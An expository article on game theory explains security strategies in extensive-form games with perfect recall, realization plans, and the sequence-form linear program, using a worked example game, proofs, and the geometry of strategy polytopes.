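# Realization plans and sequence-form linear programs for computing security strategies in games with perfect recall

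## What is a security strategy, and why is it hard to compute from a game tree?

In a two-player game, a security strategy is a randomized plan that maximizes the expected payoff a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. That guaranteed payoff is the player's security level, or maximin value, and the strategy is often called a maximin strategy. For a game given as a table, where one player chooses a row and the other a column, linear programming finds such a strategy directly. Von Stengel (1999), in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*, credits John von Neumann and George Dantzig with noticing this link in the late 1940s, when linear programming was being developed.

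Card games, auctions and negotiations unfold move by move, often with chance events and private information, so it is natural to describe them as trees. Any such tree can be converted into a table, but the table can have exponentially many rows. I. V. Romanovskii showed how to avoid the table in a 1962 paper that English-speaking researchers overlooked for decades. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo, and independently Bernhard von Stengel, rediscovered the idea in the 1990s. If the players never forget anything, it leads to a linear program about as large as the tree.

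### Game trees and what the players know

A game tree is a finite tree whose branches are moves and whose leaves, where play ends, carry payoffs. Play starts at the root. At every point before a leaf, either a player or chance picks the next branch. Chance follows fixed probabilities that both players know, as in a deck shuffle or a die roll.

Players often have to move without knowing where in the tree they are. In 1953, Harold Kuhn handled this by introducing information sets, which are sets of decision points that the player to move cannot tell apart. All the points in a set must offer the same moves, because otherwise the player could use the available moves to tell them apart. *Foundations of extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024) illustrates this with Kuhn poker, in which a dealer gives each of two players one card from a three-card deck containing a Jack, a Queen and a King. There are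 six equally likely deals. If player 1 holds the Queen, the opponent may hold the Jack or the King, and player 1's first decision points after those two deals form one information set. The whole game has twelve information sets, six for each player. If the dealer also told player 1 the opponent's card, the tree would keep its shape, but each of player 1's first decision points would become its own information set.

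The standard assumption about memory is perfect recall, which means that the same sequence of a player's own moves precedes every decision point in any one of the player's information sets. If two points in a set followed different moves by the player, a player who remembered those moves could tell the points apart. Perfect recall is a much weaker condition than perfect information, under which every player sees every move. For example, a poker player can remember all their own moves and still not know the opponent's cards. Without perfect recall, as Farina notes, solving a game can become intractable.

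### An example game

Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel published the following game in 1994. It is small enough to solve by hand, and yet it has chance moves, hidden moves and a player who may have to move twice. The payoffs are those of player 1. Chance moves first, with four possible results:

- With probability 0.4 the game ends at once and player 1 receives 5.
- With probability 0.2 play enters branch one. Player 1 picks l, which ends the game with payoff 5, or r. After r, player 2 picks p or q, and then player 1, who has not seen that choice, picks L or R. The payoffs are 10 for p and L, 15 for p and R, 20 for q and L, and −5 for q and R.
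- With probability 0.2 play enters branch two. Player 1 picks c, for a payoff of 10, or d, for a payoff of 20, and the game ends.
- With probability 0.2 play enters branch three. Player 1 picks c or d, and player 2, who has not seen that choice, picks s or t. The payoffs are 20 for c and s, 50 for c and t, 30 for d and s, and 15 for d and t.

Player 1 cannot tell branch two from branch three, so player 1 must make the same choice between c and d in both. In branch two, d is better by 10, but in branch three the better move depends on what player 2 does.

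Player 1 has three information sets, with the moves {l, r}, {L, R} and {c, d}. Player 2 has two, with the moves {p, q} and {s, t}. Both players have perfect recall. The set {L, R} contains two decision points, one after p and one after q, and player 1's own earlier move is r at both. The player to move has made no earlier move at {c, d} or at either of player 2's sets.

The game is zero-sum, so player 2 loses whatever player 1 gains and wants player 1's payoff to be small. This gives player 1 a reason to take the worst case seriously. The definition of player 1's security level does not depend on the zero-sum assumption, however, because a guarantee must hold against every opponent strategy, including those that no sensible opponent would choose.

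### Strategies and guarantees

A pure strategy fixes one move for each of a player's information sets. Player 1 has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 pure strategies and player 2 has 2 × 2 = 4. If player 1 picks l, they never choose between L and R, so pure strategies that start with l and differ only in that later move always lead to the same result. Merging these duplicates leaves player 1 with six.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The player draws one pure strategy before play begins and follows it throughout. A behavior strategy specifies a separate probability distribution over the moves at each information set, and the player makes a fresh draw on reaching each one. Kuhn proved that, under perfect recall, a player can produce the same distributions over leaves with either kind of strategy.

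Once both players have chosen strategies, the probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities of all the moves on the path to it. The expected payoff is the sum, over all leaves, of payoff times probability. If player 1 plays r, L and d while player 2 plays p and t, the immediate ending contributes 0.4 × 5 = 2, branch one 0.2 × 10 = 2, branch two 0.2 × 20 = 4 and branch three 0.2 × 15 = 3, for an expected payoff of 11. Repeating this calculation for every pair of pure strategies gives the game's normal form, a table of expected payoffs with one row for each strategy of player 1 and one column for each strategy of player 2. Merging duplicate strategies gives the reduced normal form. An asterisk below marks a move that player 1 never gets to make.

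| Player 1 | p, s | p, t | q, s | q, t | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l, ∗, c | 9 | 15 | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| l, ∗, d | 13 | 10 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| r, L, c | 10 | 16 | 12 | 18 | 10 |
| r, L, d | 14 | 11 | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| r, R, c | 11 | 17 | 7 | 13 | 7 |
| r, R, d | 15 | 12 | 11 | 8 | 8 |

Player 1's best pure strategy, (r, L, d), guarantees 11. Randomizing raises the guarantee to 13 if player 1 plays (r, L, c), (r, L, d) and (r, R, d) with probability 1/3 each. If player 2 plays p and s, the expected payoff is (10 + 14 + 15)/3 = 13. The other columns give (16 + 11 + 12)/3, (12 + 16 + 11)/3 and (18 + 13 + 8)/3, which also equal 13.

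Player 1 cannot guarantee more than 13. If player 2 picks p with probability 5/6 and, independently, s with probability 5/9, the four rows that start with r each give an expected payoff of 13, and the two that start with l each give about 11.67. No mixture of the rows can exceed 13 against this opponent, so 13 is player 1's security level.

Randomizing raises the guaranteed payoff from 11 to 13 because player 2 can no longer tailor a reply to a fixed choice. A player who always picks L in branch one gets only 10 if player 2 answers with p. Picking R one time in three lowers the expected payoff against q and raises it against p, so that both equal 11⅔. In branches two and three together, always picking d yields 20 + 15 = 35 against t, while picking c one time in three yields 43⅓ against either reply. The branch totals of 11⅔ and 43⅓ add up to 55, and multiplying by 0.2 and adding the 2 from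 the immediate ending gives 13.

The guarantee holds even if player 2 knows player 1's probabilities, as long as player 2 does not learn the result of the draw. It covers only player 1's average payoff. In a single play, player 1 may well receive 5, but loses 5 if the moves are R and q.

### The linear program for a payoff matrix

Finding the three strategies above took some ingenuity, but a linear program makes the search mechanical. A linear program is the problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a linear function of several variables, subject to linear equations and inequalities. "Linear" means that the variables are only multiplied by fixed numbers and added, never multiplied by one another. Standard algorithms such as Dantzig's simplex method solve linear programs with very many variables.

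Let aᵢⱼ be the expected payoff to player 1 in row i and column j of the table, xᵢ the probability that player 1 plays row i, and yⱼ the probability that player 2 plays column j. Player 1's expected payoff is the sum of xᵢaᵢⱼyⱼ over all i and j. Player 1 wants to choose x to maximize the smallest value of this sum over all possible y.

As it stands this is a maximization with a minimization inside it, and the inner problem ranges over infinitely many mixed strategies of player 2. But against a fixed x, a mixed strategy of player 2 only averages the payoffs of the columns, and an average is never below the smallest number that goes into it. It is enough to check player 1's strategy against each column separately. A new variable v then stands for the guaranteed amount, and the requirement that every column yield at least v becomes a list of linear inequalities:

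```
maximize    v
subject to  x₁a₁ⱼ + x₂a₂ⱼ + … + xₘaₘⱼ ≥ v    for every column j
            x₁ + x₂ + … + xₘ = 1
            x₁, x₂, …, xₘ ≥ 0
```

Here m is the number of rows. Maximizing pushes v up until it meets the lowest of the column payoffs, so at the optimum v is exactly what x guarantees. For the example game the program has seven variables, namely six probabilities and v, with one inequality for each of the four columns. The inequality for p and s is

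```
9x₁ + 13x₂ + 10x₃ + 14x₄ + 11x₅ + 15x₆ ≥ v
```

and an optimal solution is x₃ = x₄ = x₆ = 1/3 with v = 13.

Player 2 solves a mirror-image program to find column probabilities y and the smallest number u such that no row yields more than u. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the two programs have the same optimal value in a zero-sum game, and this number is called the value of the game.

If all the entries of the table are positive, the program has an even simpler form, which appears in von Stengel's lecture slides *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*. Dividing every xᵢ by v removes v from the inequalities. Each column now has to yield at least 1, and the new variables sum to 1/v, so maximizing v means minimizing that sum. In the example, the three positive variables become 1/39 each, and their sum is 1/13. If the table has negative entries, adding a large enough constant to every entry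 makes them all positive. This raises the value by that constant and doesn't change the optimal strategies.

### How the table outgrows the tree

The problem therefore has a satisfactory answer for a payoff table, but a game tree is harder because its table can have very many rows and columns. A pure strategy picks one move at each information set, so the number of pure strategies is the product of the numbers of moves. A player with ℓ information sets and two moves at each has 2^ℓ pure strategies. A simplified poker game of Kuhn's, mentioned in von Stengel's slides, has 13 information sets and therefore 8,192 pure strategies. In the three-card version that Farina uses, each player has six information sets and therefore 64 pure strategies.

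The simplest tree with this growth has only two rounds of moves. Player 2 picks one of ℓ moves, then player 1 sees that move and answers left or right. The tree has 3ℓ + 1 points. With ℓ = 30, it has only 91 points, but player 1 has 2³⁰ pure strategies, which is more than a billion.

Merging duplicates does not help in the two-round tree. It works only where a player's own earlier move has made an information set unreachable, as l does for the choice between L and R. Here player 1 has no earlier move, and player 2's choice can lead to any of the 30 decisions. Von Stengel's survey calls information sets parallel when the player's own earlier moves do not distinguish them. They arise whenever a player learns something about what the other player has done, and a strategy must then specify a move at each.

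Player 1 can solve the two-round game more easily by looking at each of the 30 decisions separately, picking the better answer, and replacing the decision by its payoff. This method solves subgames first. A subgame is a part of the tree that fully contains every information set it touches. Branch one of the example game is a subgame, so a player can work out its value of 11⅔ without looking at the rest of the tree. Branches two and three are not subgames, because the information set {c, d} contains nodes from both.

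A harder example therefore needs to have no subgames and only a few moves at each decision point. Von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman (2002), in *Computing normal form perfect equilibria for extensive two-person games*, study trees that meet both conditions. Two players alternate, choosing between two moves each turn, and the player to move knows every earlier move except the opponent's latest one. Every information set except the root then contains two decision points, so no part of the tree forms a subgame.

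One such tree has nine moves on every path, five by player 1 and four by player 2. After merging, a pure strategy of player 1 specifies the first and second moves at one information set each. By their third move, player 1 has learned player 2's first choice and needs a plan for both possibilities. The fourth move needs a plan for four possibilities and the fifth for eight. That makes 1 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 16 decisions, all of which may matter, so player 1 has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 merged strategies. Player 2 has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 decisions and 32,768 merged strategies. The following table shows the growth for player 1.

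| Moves on each path | Points in the tree | Player 1's information sets | Pure strategies | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 63 | 11 | 2,048 | 16 |
| 7 | 255 | 43 | about 8.8 trillion | 256 |
| 9 | 1,023 | 171 | about 3 × 10⁵¹ | 65,536 |

Merging greatly shrinks the table and makes it look manageable for smaller trees, but the number of strategies still grows quickly with the size of the tree. In a tree of this type with n points and an odd number of moves on each path, player 1 has about 2^(√n/2) merged strategies, where the exponent is half the square root of n. This number grows more slowly than 2ⁿ but faster than any power of n.

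With nine moves, the payoff table has 65,536 × 32,768 entries, about 2.1 billion, for a tree with only 512 leaves. In experiments on a computer from around 2000, von Stengel and colleagues could not store the normal form for trees with eight or more moves on each path. Current machines can store two billion numbers, but a tenth move brings the table to 2⁴⁷ entries, roughly 140 trillion, so better hardware raises the limit by only a move or two.

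The obstacle is writing out the table, but some algorithms work with pure strategies without doing so. In 1972, Robert Wilson proposed storing only the pure strategies currently in use and generating others from the tree as needed. More recently, as Farina reports, researchers found that a well-known learning procedure for payoff tables, optimistic multiplicative weights update, can run on the exponentially large table of a game tree in polynomial time, with exact results. The procedure keeps raising the probabilities of strategies that have done well. Farina concludes that the old belief that the normal form is infeasible was unfounded. The classical linear program, however, requires writing down a variable for every row and an inequality for every column.

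### Why behavior strategies alone do not help

A behavior strategy needs only one probability per move. Player 1 has six moves in the example game and 342 in the tree with 1,023 points, compared with 65,536 merged pure strategies in that tree. By Kuhn's theorem, a player with perfect recall loses nothing by using behavior strategies.

They also remove a lot of redundancy. The security strategy above, with probability 1/3 on each of three rows, amounts to always picking r, picking L with probability 2/3 and picking c with probability 1/3. A different mixed strategy, with probabilities 2/9, 4/9, 1/9 and 2/9 on the four rows that start with r, has the same effect at every information set, so no opponent could distinguish the two. They are still different solutions to the linear program for the table.

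The trouble appears in the formula for the expected payoff. Write X for the probabilities of player 1's moves and Y for those of player 2's. Branch one contributes 0.2 times

```
5·Xₗ + 10·Xᵣ·Yₚ·X_L + 15·Xᵣ·Yₚ·X_R + 20·Xᵣ·Y_q·X_L − 5·Xᵣ·Y_q·X_R
```

where Xₗ and Xᵣ belong to the opening moves l and r, and X_L and X_R to the later moves L and R. Products of one player's variables with the other's are harmless. They occur in the payoff table as well, and they turn into ordinary linear terms as soon as one player's strategy is fixed. But Xᵣ and X_L both belong to player 1. Even against an opponent whose strategy is completely known, player 1's payoff contains a product of two unknowns, and the problem is no longer a linear program. Farina makes the same point with Kuhn poker, where a player who checks and later folds contributes the product of those two probabilities.

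In a linear program, the point halfway between two permissible solutions is always permissible. Suppose that player 2 always picks q, and that player 1 wants at least 5 from branch one. Player 1 can get 5 by always picking l and planning R for the later choice, which is then never reached. Player 1 can also always pick r and then pick L with probability 0.4, which gives 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 5 = 5. Halfway between the two, player 1 picks r with probability 0.5 and L with probability 0.2. The payoff after r is then 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 5 = 0, so the whole branch gives only 2.5. Since the halfway point falls short of 5, no linear program in these probabilities can express the requirement.

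Tossing a coin between the two original strategies would still give 5, so averaging the probabilities move by move differs from randomizing between strategies. After the coin toss, player 1 reaches the choice between L and R only if the coin selected the strategy that starts with r, and then plays L with probability 0.4. The halfway point also gives weight to the other strategy's plan to play R, which would never be carried out after a coin toss.

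A search that improves a behavior strategy by small steps can get stuck for the same reason. Against q, the payoff in branch one is 5 + Xᵣ(25X_L − 10). When X_L is below 0.4, increasing Xᵣ lowers the payoff, and when Xᵣ is zero, changing X_L has no effect. A player who starts with a strategy of always choosing l, and choosing R if that move is ever reached, therefore can't raise the guarantee in branch one above 5 by any small change, even though 11⅔ is available.

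Mixed strategies keep the problem linear but need too many variables. Using behavior strategies reduces the number of variables, but the problem becomes nonlinear because it contains products of the probabilities of a player's own successive moves, such as r and then L. Under perfect recall, there are no more of these move sequences than nodes in the tree. Each product can therefore be treated as a single variable, and the resulting list of probabilities is a realization plan.

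## What is a realization plan, and why can it replace a strategy?

A realization plan stores each product of a player's successive move probabilities, such as Xᵣ·X_L for r and then L, as a single number. Player 1 can optimize over these products and then divide to recover the probabilities of the individual moves. This works only if the products capture everything about a strategy that affects play, and if it is easy to check whether a list of numbers comes from a strategy. Both conditions hold under perfect recall, and the check takes only a few linear equations.

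### Sequences and realization weights

A sequence is the list of a player's own moves on the path from the root to some point of the tree. It is empty (written ∅) if the player has not moved yet. In the example game, player 1 has seven sequences (∅, l, r, rL, rR, c and d) and player 2 has five (∅, p, q, s and t). On the path to the leaf in branch one that pays 15, player 1's sequence is rR and player 2's is p. The moves r and c never appear together in a sequence, because no path contains both.

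Under perfect recall, a player's last move determines the whole sequence of that player's moves. The same sequence of the player's own moves, σₕ, leads to every decision point in an information set h, so a move c at h always ends the same sequence, σₕc. The player therefore has one sequence for each move, plus the empty sequence.

The realization weight of a sequence is the probability that the player's strategy makes all the moves in it. Under a behavior strategy, this is the product of the probabilities of those moves. Under a mixed strategy, it is the total probability of the pure strategies that prescribe every one of them. The empty sequence always has weight 1. A realization plan is the vector of all these weights, x for player 1 and y for player 2. (In the linear program for the payoff table, x had an entry for each row. From here on it has an entry for each sequence.)

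Player 1's security strategy plays (r, L, c), (r, L, d) and (r, R, d) with probability 1/3 each. All three start with r, two continue with L, and one picks c, which gives the following plan.

| Sequence | ∅ | l | r | rL | rR | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The weights add up to 4, so they are not a probability distribution over sequences. A pure strategy such as (r, L, d) makes the moves in ∅, r, rL and d, so it contributes to the weight of each. A weight also doesn't depend on whether the opponent and chance give the player an opportunity to move. The sequence c has weight 1/3, but play reaches the choice between c and d only if chance picks branch two or three, so player 1 plays c in about 13 percent of games.

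### Why strategies with equal weights are equivalent

The probability of reaching a leaf is a product of move probabilities, and grouping the moves by who makes them gives

```
probability of leaf = (chance probability) · x(σ₁) · y(σ₂)
```

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two players' sequences on the path. For the leaf after r, p and R, this is 0.2·x(rR)·y(p). If player 1 uses the security strategy and player 2 picks p with probability 5/6, it equals 0.2 × 1/3 × 5/6, or about 0.056.

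The formula also holds for mixed strategies. Play ends at the leaf exactly when player 1 has drawn a pure strategy that prescribes every move in σ₁, player 2 has drawn one that prescribes every move in σ₂, and the chance moves are those on the path to the leaf. These three events are independent, so their probabilities multiply.

Player 1's strategy affects the formula only through x. Two strategies with the same plan therefore produce the same distribution over leaves against every opponent, and they guarantee the same expected payoff whatever the payoffs at the leaves. Conversely, suppose two plans differ at some sequence σ, and player 2 makes every move that leads to a point of the tree where σ is player 1's sequence. Play then reaches that point with different probabilities under the two plans, provided that every chance move has positive probability. Kuhn called strategies realization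 equivalent if they give every point of the tree the same probability against each opponent strategy. Von Stengel states as a theorem that two mixed strategies are realization equivalent if and only if they have the same realization plan.

In the example game, infinitely many mixed strategies share the security plan, so they are all a single solution in terms of sequences. Player 1 can play (r, L, c), (r, L, d), (r, R, c) and (r, R, d) with probabilities t, 2/3 − t, 1/3 − t and t, for any t between 0 and 1/3. The original three-way mixture has t = 1/3. With t = 2/9, player 1 chooses between L and R independently of the choice between c and d. With t = 0, only two pure strategies remain, (r, L, d) with probability 2/3 and (r, R, c) with probability 1/3, and this mixture also yields 13 in every column of the payoff table.

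*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) stores the same information in a vector with one entry per leaf, which it calls the realization form of a strategy. Leaves that share a player's sequence have the same entry, so a realization plan, which has one entry per sequence, is usually shorter. In the example game, player 1's twelve leaf entries repeat the weights of six sequences.

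### The equations that characterize a plan

Since player 1 will be choosing weights and not strategies, it is necessary to know which vectors of weights are possible. The answer is a theorem. For a player with perfect recall, a vector x with one entry per sequence is the realization plan of some mixed strategy if and only if

```
x(σ) ≥ 0                               for every sequence σ
x(∅) = 1
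sum of x(σₕc) over the moves c at h = x(σₕ)    for every information set h
```

The last line requires the weights of the continuations at each information set to add up to the weight of the sequence leading to it. Von Stengel's survey credits the theorem to Koller and Megiddo (1992) and to his own *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies* (1996). Reinhard Selten had already defined such strategy spaces in 1988 for their linearity, though not for computation.

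For player 1 in the example game, the equations are

```
x(∅) = 1
x(l) + x(r) = x(∅)
x(rL) + x(rR) = x(r)
x(c) + x(d) = x(∅)
```

Player 1 splits the full weight of ∅ between l and r, and splits the same full weight again between c and d, because chance determines which of the two choices player 1 faces and player 1 needs a complete plan for each. With parallel information sets treated this way, each additional one adds only a few entries to a realization plan, so the description stays small.

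With the sequences in the order ∅, l, r, rL, rR, c, d, moving everything except the constant to the left gives the matrix equation Ex = e:

```
          ∅   l   r  rL  rR   c   d

     [    1   0   0   0   0   0   0  ]         [ 1 ]
E =  [   −1   1   1   0   0   0   0  ]    e =  [ 0 ]
     [    0   0  −1   1   1   0   0  ]         [ 0 ]
     [   −1   0   0   0   0   1   1  ]         [ 0 ]
```

Each row after the top one belongs to an information set. It has −1 in the column of the sequence leading there and 1 in the columns of the continuations. Player 2's constraints Fy = f look the same, with the sequences in the order ∅, p, q, s, t:

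```
          ∅   p   q   s   t

     [    1   0   0   0   0  ]         [ 1 ]
F =  [   −1   1   1   0   0  ]    f =  [ 0 ]
     [   −1   0   0   1   1  ]         [ 0 ]
```

Player 2 chooses between p and q only if player 1 has picked r, but r does not appear in F. The weights y(p) and y(q) add up to 1 even if player 1 always picks l, because they describe what player 2 would do if the choice arose.

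In general, a plan has one more entry than the player has moves, and it satisfies one more equation than the player has information sets. The table compares these numbers with the number of pure strategies left after merging duplicates.

| Player | Merged pure strategies | Sequences | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, example game | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Player 2, three-card Kuhn poker | 64 | 13 | 7 |
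| Player 1, alternating tree with nine moves per path | 65,536 | 343 | 172 |
| Player 1, two-round tree with 30 decisions | about 1.07 billion | 61 | 31 |

In the example game the plan is actually longer than the list of merged strategies, so the benefit shows up only in larger trees.

### Proof of the theorem

If x comes from a pure strategy, the weight of a sequence is 1 if the strategy prescribes all of its moves and 0 otherwise. If the strategy prescribes every move in σₕ, it also prescribes exactly one move at h, so one continuation has weight 1 and the others have weight 0. If it departs from σₕ, then σₕ and all of its continuations have weight 0. The equation for h holds in both cases. The plan of a mixed strategy is the average of the plans of its pure strategies, weighted by their probabilities, and an average of vectors that satisfy a linear equation also satisfies it.

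For the other direction, start with a vector x that meets the conditions and construct a strategy from it. At an information set h where x(σₕ) is positive, give each move c the probability

```
β(c) = x(σₕc) / x(σₕ)
```

The equation for h ensures that these probabilities add up to 1. Where x(σₕ) is zero, choose any probabilities. This produces a behavior strategy. For a sequence of three moves a, b and c, its realization weight is

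```
x(a)/x(∅) · x(ab)/x(a) · x(abc)/x(ab)  =  x(abc)/x(∅)  =  x(abc)
```

because each numerator cancels the next denominator. The product telescopes in the same way for a sequence of any length. *Baseball, An Extensive-Form Game-Theoretic Duel* (2026) presents this argument as an induction on the length of the sequence.

The formula is undefined when a denominator is zero, but the result still holds. Suppose x(a) is positive and x(ab) is zero. The strategy then plays b with probability zero, so the product of the three move probabilities is zero whatever the player plans to do after ab. The entry x(abc) is also zero, because the continuations of ab have nonnegative weights that add up to x(ab).

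The player can get a mixed strategy by independently drawing one move at every information set, with probabilities β, before play begins and then following the resulting pure strategy. The probability of drawing all the moves in a sequence is the product of the moves' probabilities, so the mixed strategy also has realization plan x.

The proof uses perfect recall when it divides by x(σₕ). Without perfect recall, one point in an information set could follow the player's own move P and another could follow the player's own move Q. A move c at this set would then end two sequences, Pc and Qc, and the ratios x(Pc)/x(P) and x(Qc)/x(Q) could differ. The construction fails in that case because a player who cannot tell the two points apart must play c with the same probability at both. Perfect recall also ensures that no path visits an information set twice, because the later visit would follow a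 longer list of the player's own moves. This matters for the advance draws, which fix only one move per information set and would force the player to repeat it on every visit.

### Converting between plans and move probabilities

Turning a plan into instructions for play takes one division per move. For the security plan, L has probability (2/3)/1 = 2/3 and R has probability (1/3)/1 = 1/3, while c and d keep their values from the plan, 1/3 and 2/3. Multiplying the move probabilities along each sequence recovers the plan.

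The division has more effect when the earlier move is uncertain. In the previous section, two strategies each got 5 from branch one against q, but averaging their move probabilities gave a strategy worth only 2.5. Averaging their realization weights gives a different result.

| Strategy | x(l) | x(r) | x(rL) | x(rR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always l, planning R | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always r, then L with probability 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
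| Halfway between | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

At the halfway point, player 1 picks r half the time and then picks L with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The payoff against q is 5 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.2 − 5 × 0.3 = 5, as it is for the two original strategies. Averaging two plans has the same effect as tossing a coin to choose between their strategies, so the halfway point achieves any payoff that both strategies achieve.

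The table no longer shows a plan to play R after l, because R has weight zero under a strategy that never picks r. Computing the probabilities of L and R from the "always l" plan would mean dividing 0 by 0. Any probabilities will do there, since they don't change the distribution over leaves, and von Stengel's survey suggests making all moves equally likely. The choice can still matter if player 1 picks r by mistake.

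Many restrictions on individual moves also remain linear in the weights. Player 1 picks L after r with probability x(rL)/x(r), so requiring this probability to be at least 0.1 becomes x(rL) ≥ 0.1·x(r). *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) uses this for a more complicated restriction, which requires the move probabilities at each information set to be a mixture of the reorderings of one fixed list of positive numbers. An information set with m moves has up to m! reorderings, or more than three million for ten moves. The paper avoids listing them by adding m² auxiliary variables per information set, or 100 for ten moves, and proves that the resulting linear constraints describe exactly the permitted plans.

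### Kuhn's theorem as a corollary

Kuhn's theorem, which the previous section used without proof, can now be proved in a few lines. For a player with perfect recall, adding up the probabilities of pure strategies in any mixed strategy gives its realization plan. This plan satisfies the equations, so dividing each weight by the one before it gives a behavior strategy with the same plan. Strategies with the same plan are equivalent against every opponent. Conversely, drawing all moves independently in advance turns a behavior strategy into an equivalent mixed strategy. *Game Theory Explorer* (2014), a paper about software for solving games, likewise presents the theorem as a consequence of using sequences.

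A mixed strategy can link a player's moves at different information sets in ways that a behavior strategy cannot. In the three-way security mixture, for example, player 1 never combines R with c. The equivalent behavior strategy picks R and c independently, each with probability 1/3, so it combines them with probability 1/9. The difference has no effect because no single play of the game includes both choices. Player 1 chooses between L and R only in branch one, and between c and d only in branches two and three.

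A player who first picks r might want the next move to depend on that choice. A behavior strategy can express this dependence because the player remembers the earlier move. Only one sequence of the player's own moves leads to each information set, so the probabilities there can be chosen to suit that sequence. If the player could forget, this argument would fail, and so would the equivalence between mixed and behavior strategies. In Foo and Schipper's (2025) statement of Kuhn's theorem, a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavior strategy.

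### The set of plans as a polytope

The vectors that satisfy Ex = e and x ≥ 0 form a polytope, which is a bounded region with flat sides and finitely many corners. For player 1 in the example game, seven weights and four equations leave three numbers free. Once player 1 has settled on x(r), x(rL) and x(c), the equations determine the rest, and the only remaining conditions are

```
0 ≤ x(rL) ≤ x(r) ≤ 1
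0 ≤ x(c) ≤ 1
```

The permitted pairs of x(r) and x(rL) form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). These correspond to picking l, picking r and then R, and picking r and then L. x(c) can be anywhere between 0 and 1 regardless of the other two, so the region is a triangular prism. Its six corners correspond to the six rows of the reduced payoff table. Player 2's plans form a square, whose four corners correspond to the four columns.

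This correspondence holds in general. The plan of a pure strategy contains only zeros and ones. Since every weight is between 0 and 1, such a plan cannot lie halfway between two other plans, so it must be a corner. There are no other corners, because the theorem shows that every plan is an average of the plans of pure strategies. *Simple Uncoupled No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (2021) notes that the plans made up of zeros and ones match the merged pure strategies one to one.

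The security plan has x(r) = 1, x(rL) = 2/3 and x(c) = 1/3, which puts it on the rectangular face of the prism where player 1 always picks r. It lies on the diagonal of that face between the corners (r, L, d) and (r, R, c), one third of the way from (r, L, d), so mixing those two pure strategies is enough to produce it.

The mixed strategies over the six rows form a five-dimensional region, and computing realization weights maps it onto the three-dimensional prism. The reduction is much greater in larger games. In the two-round tree with 30 decisions, Player 1's plans form a 30-dimensional cube, because the probability of answering left at each decision can be anything from 0 to 1. The cube has more than a billion corners, which a table of pure strategies must list, but only 60 flat sides, which the constraints on a realization plan describe. Von Stengel's survey notes that this mapping reduces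 both the dimension and the number of sides from exponential to linear size.

### How many pure strategies a mixed strategy needs

The geometry also limits how many pure strategies a player needs to mix. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point of a d-dimensional polytope is a weighted average of at most d + 1 of its corners. The dimension of a player's set of plans is the number of sequences minus the number of equations, so player 1 in the example game never needs more than 3 + 1 = 4 pure strategies. In the alternating tree with nine moves per path, player 1 has 65,536 merged strategies but needs at most 343 − 172 + 1 = 172 of them to reproduce the effect of any given mixture, though which ones depends on the mixture.

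The number of pure strategies a player needs can't exceed the number of leaves. A tree that consists of a single point has one leaf. Turning a leaf into a decision point with m moves removes one leaf and adds m, so each decision point adds m − 1 leaves. An information set with m moves also adds m − 1 to the dimension of the set of plans, but only once, however many decision points it contains. The example game has 12 leaves, and player 1 needs only 4 pure strategies.

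Koller and Megiddo showed in *Finding mixed strategies with small supports in extensive form games* (1996) that every mixed strategy has an equivalent one whose support, the set of pure strategies it plays with positive probability, is no larger than the game tree. They also showed how to construct such a strategy from a behavior strategy in polynomial time. The bound also holds for a player with imperfect recall, but finding a mixed strategy with small support from the realization weights is then NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

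Celli and colleagues describe a simple construction in *Learning to Correlate in Multi-Player General-Sum Sequential Games* (2019). It starts by giving each leaf the realization weight of the player's sequence there. It then repeats the following steps until all the weights are zero:

1. For each pure strategy, find the smallest remaining weight among the leaves that the strategy allows play to reach.
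2. Select the pure strategy for which this smallest weight is largest, and give it that weight as its probability.
3. Subtract this probability from the weights of all the leaves that the selected strategy allows play to reach.

For the security plan, the leaf after the immediate ending starts with weight 1, the leaves after rL and d with 2/3, those after rR and c with 1/3, and the leaf after l with 0. The smallest weight among the leaves consistent with the pure strategy (r, L, d) is 2/3. For every other pure strategy it is at most 1/3, so (r, L, d) gets probability 2/3. After 2/3 is subtracted from the weight of each of its leaves, the immediate ending and the leaves after rR and c have weight 1/3, and the others have weight 0. The strategy (r, R, c) gets the remaining probability of 1/3, and the procedure stops with the two-strategy mixture found earlier.

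Every round reduces at least one leaf's weight to zero, so there can be no more rounds than leaves. Under perfect recall, the procedure never gets stuck. The remaining weights still satisfy the equations for a plan, except that the empty sequence has a weight below 1. As long as that weight is positive, each information set the player can still reach has a move with positive weight, and together these moves form a usable pure strategy. Celli and colleagues prove that the running time grows at most with the square of the number of leaves.

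Linear programming can also be used to find a mixed strategy equivalent to a realization plan. *Bayesian Persuasion with Sequential Games* (2019) treats the probabilities of the pure strategies as unknowns and includes one constraint for each sequence. The program has exponentially many variables, but a linear program that has an optimal solution also has one with no more nonzero variables than constraints. Some equivalent mixed strategy therefore uses at most as many pure strategies as the player has sequences, and the paper shows how to find one in polynomial time.

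The same reasoning applies when a mediator draws pure strategies for several players jointly and recommends moves to them. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2025) uses Carathéodory's theorem to show that the mediator can reproduce the probabilities of reaching any *k* points in the tree by randomizing over at most *k* + 1 combinations of pure strategies.

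Small supports are useful for algorithms that store pure strategies explicitly. Wilson's 1972 method, as he described it, did not limit the number of strategies stored. Koller and Megiddo added a system of equations for the leaf weights, which keeps that number small throughout the computation. They also used the bound on support size to construct the first exponential-time algorithm for finding all equilibria of an arbitrary two-player game tree. The algorithm searches only among mixtures with small supports.

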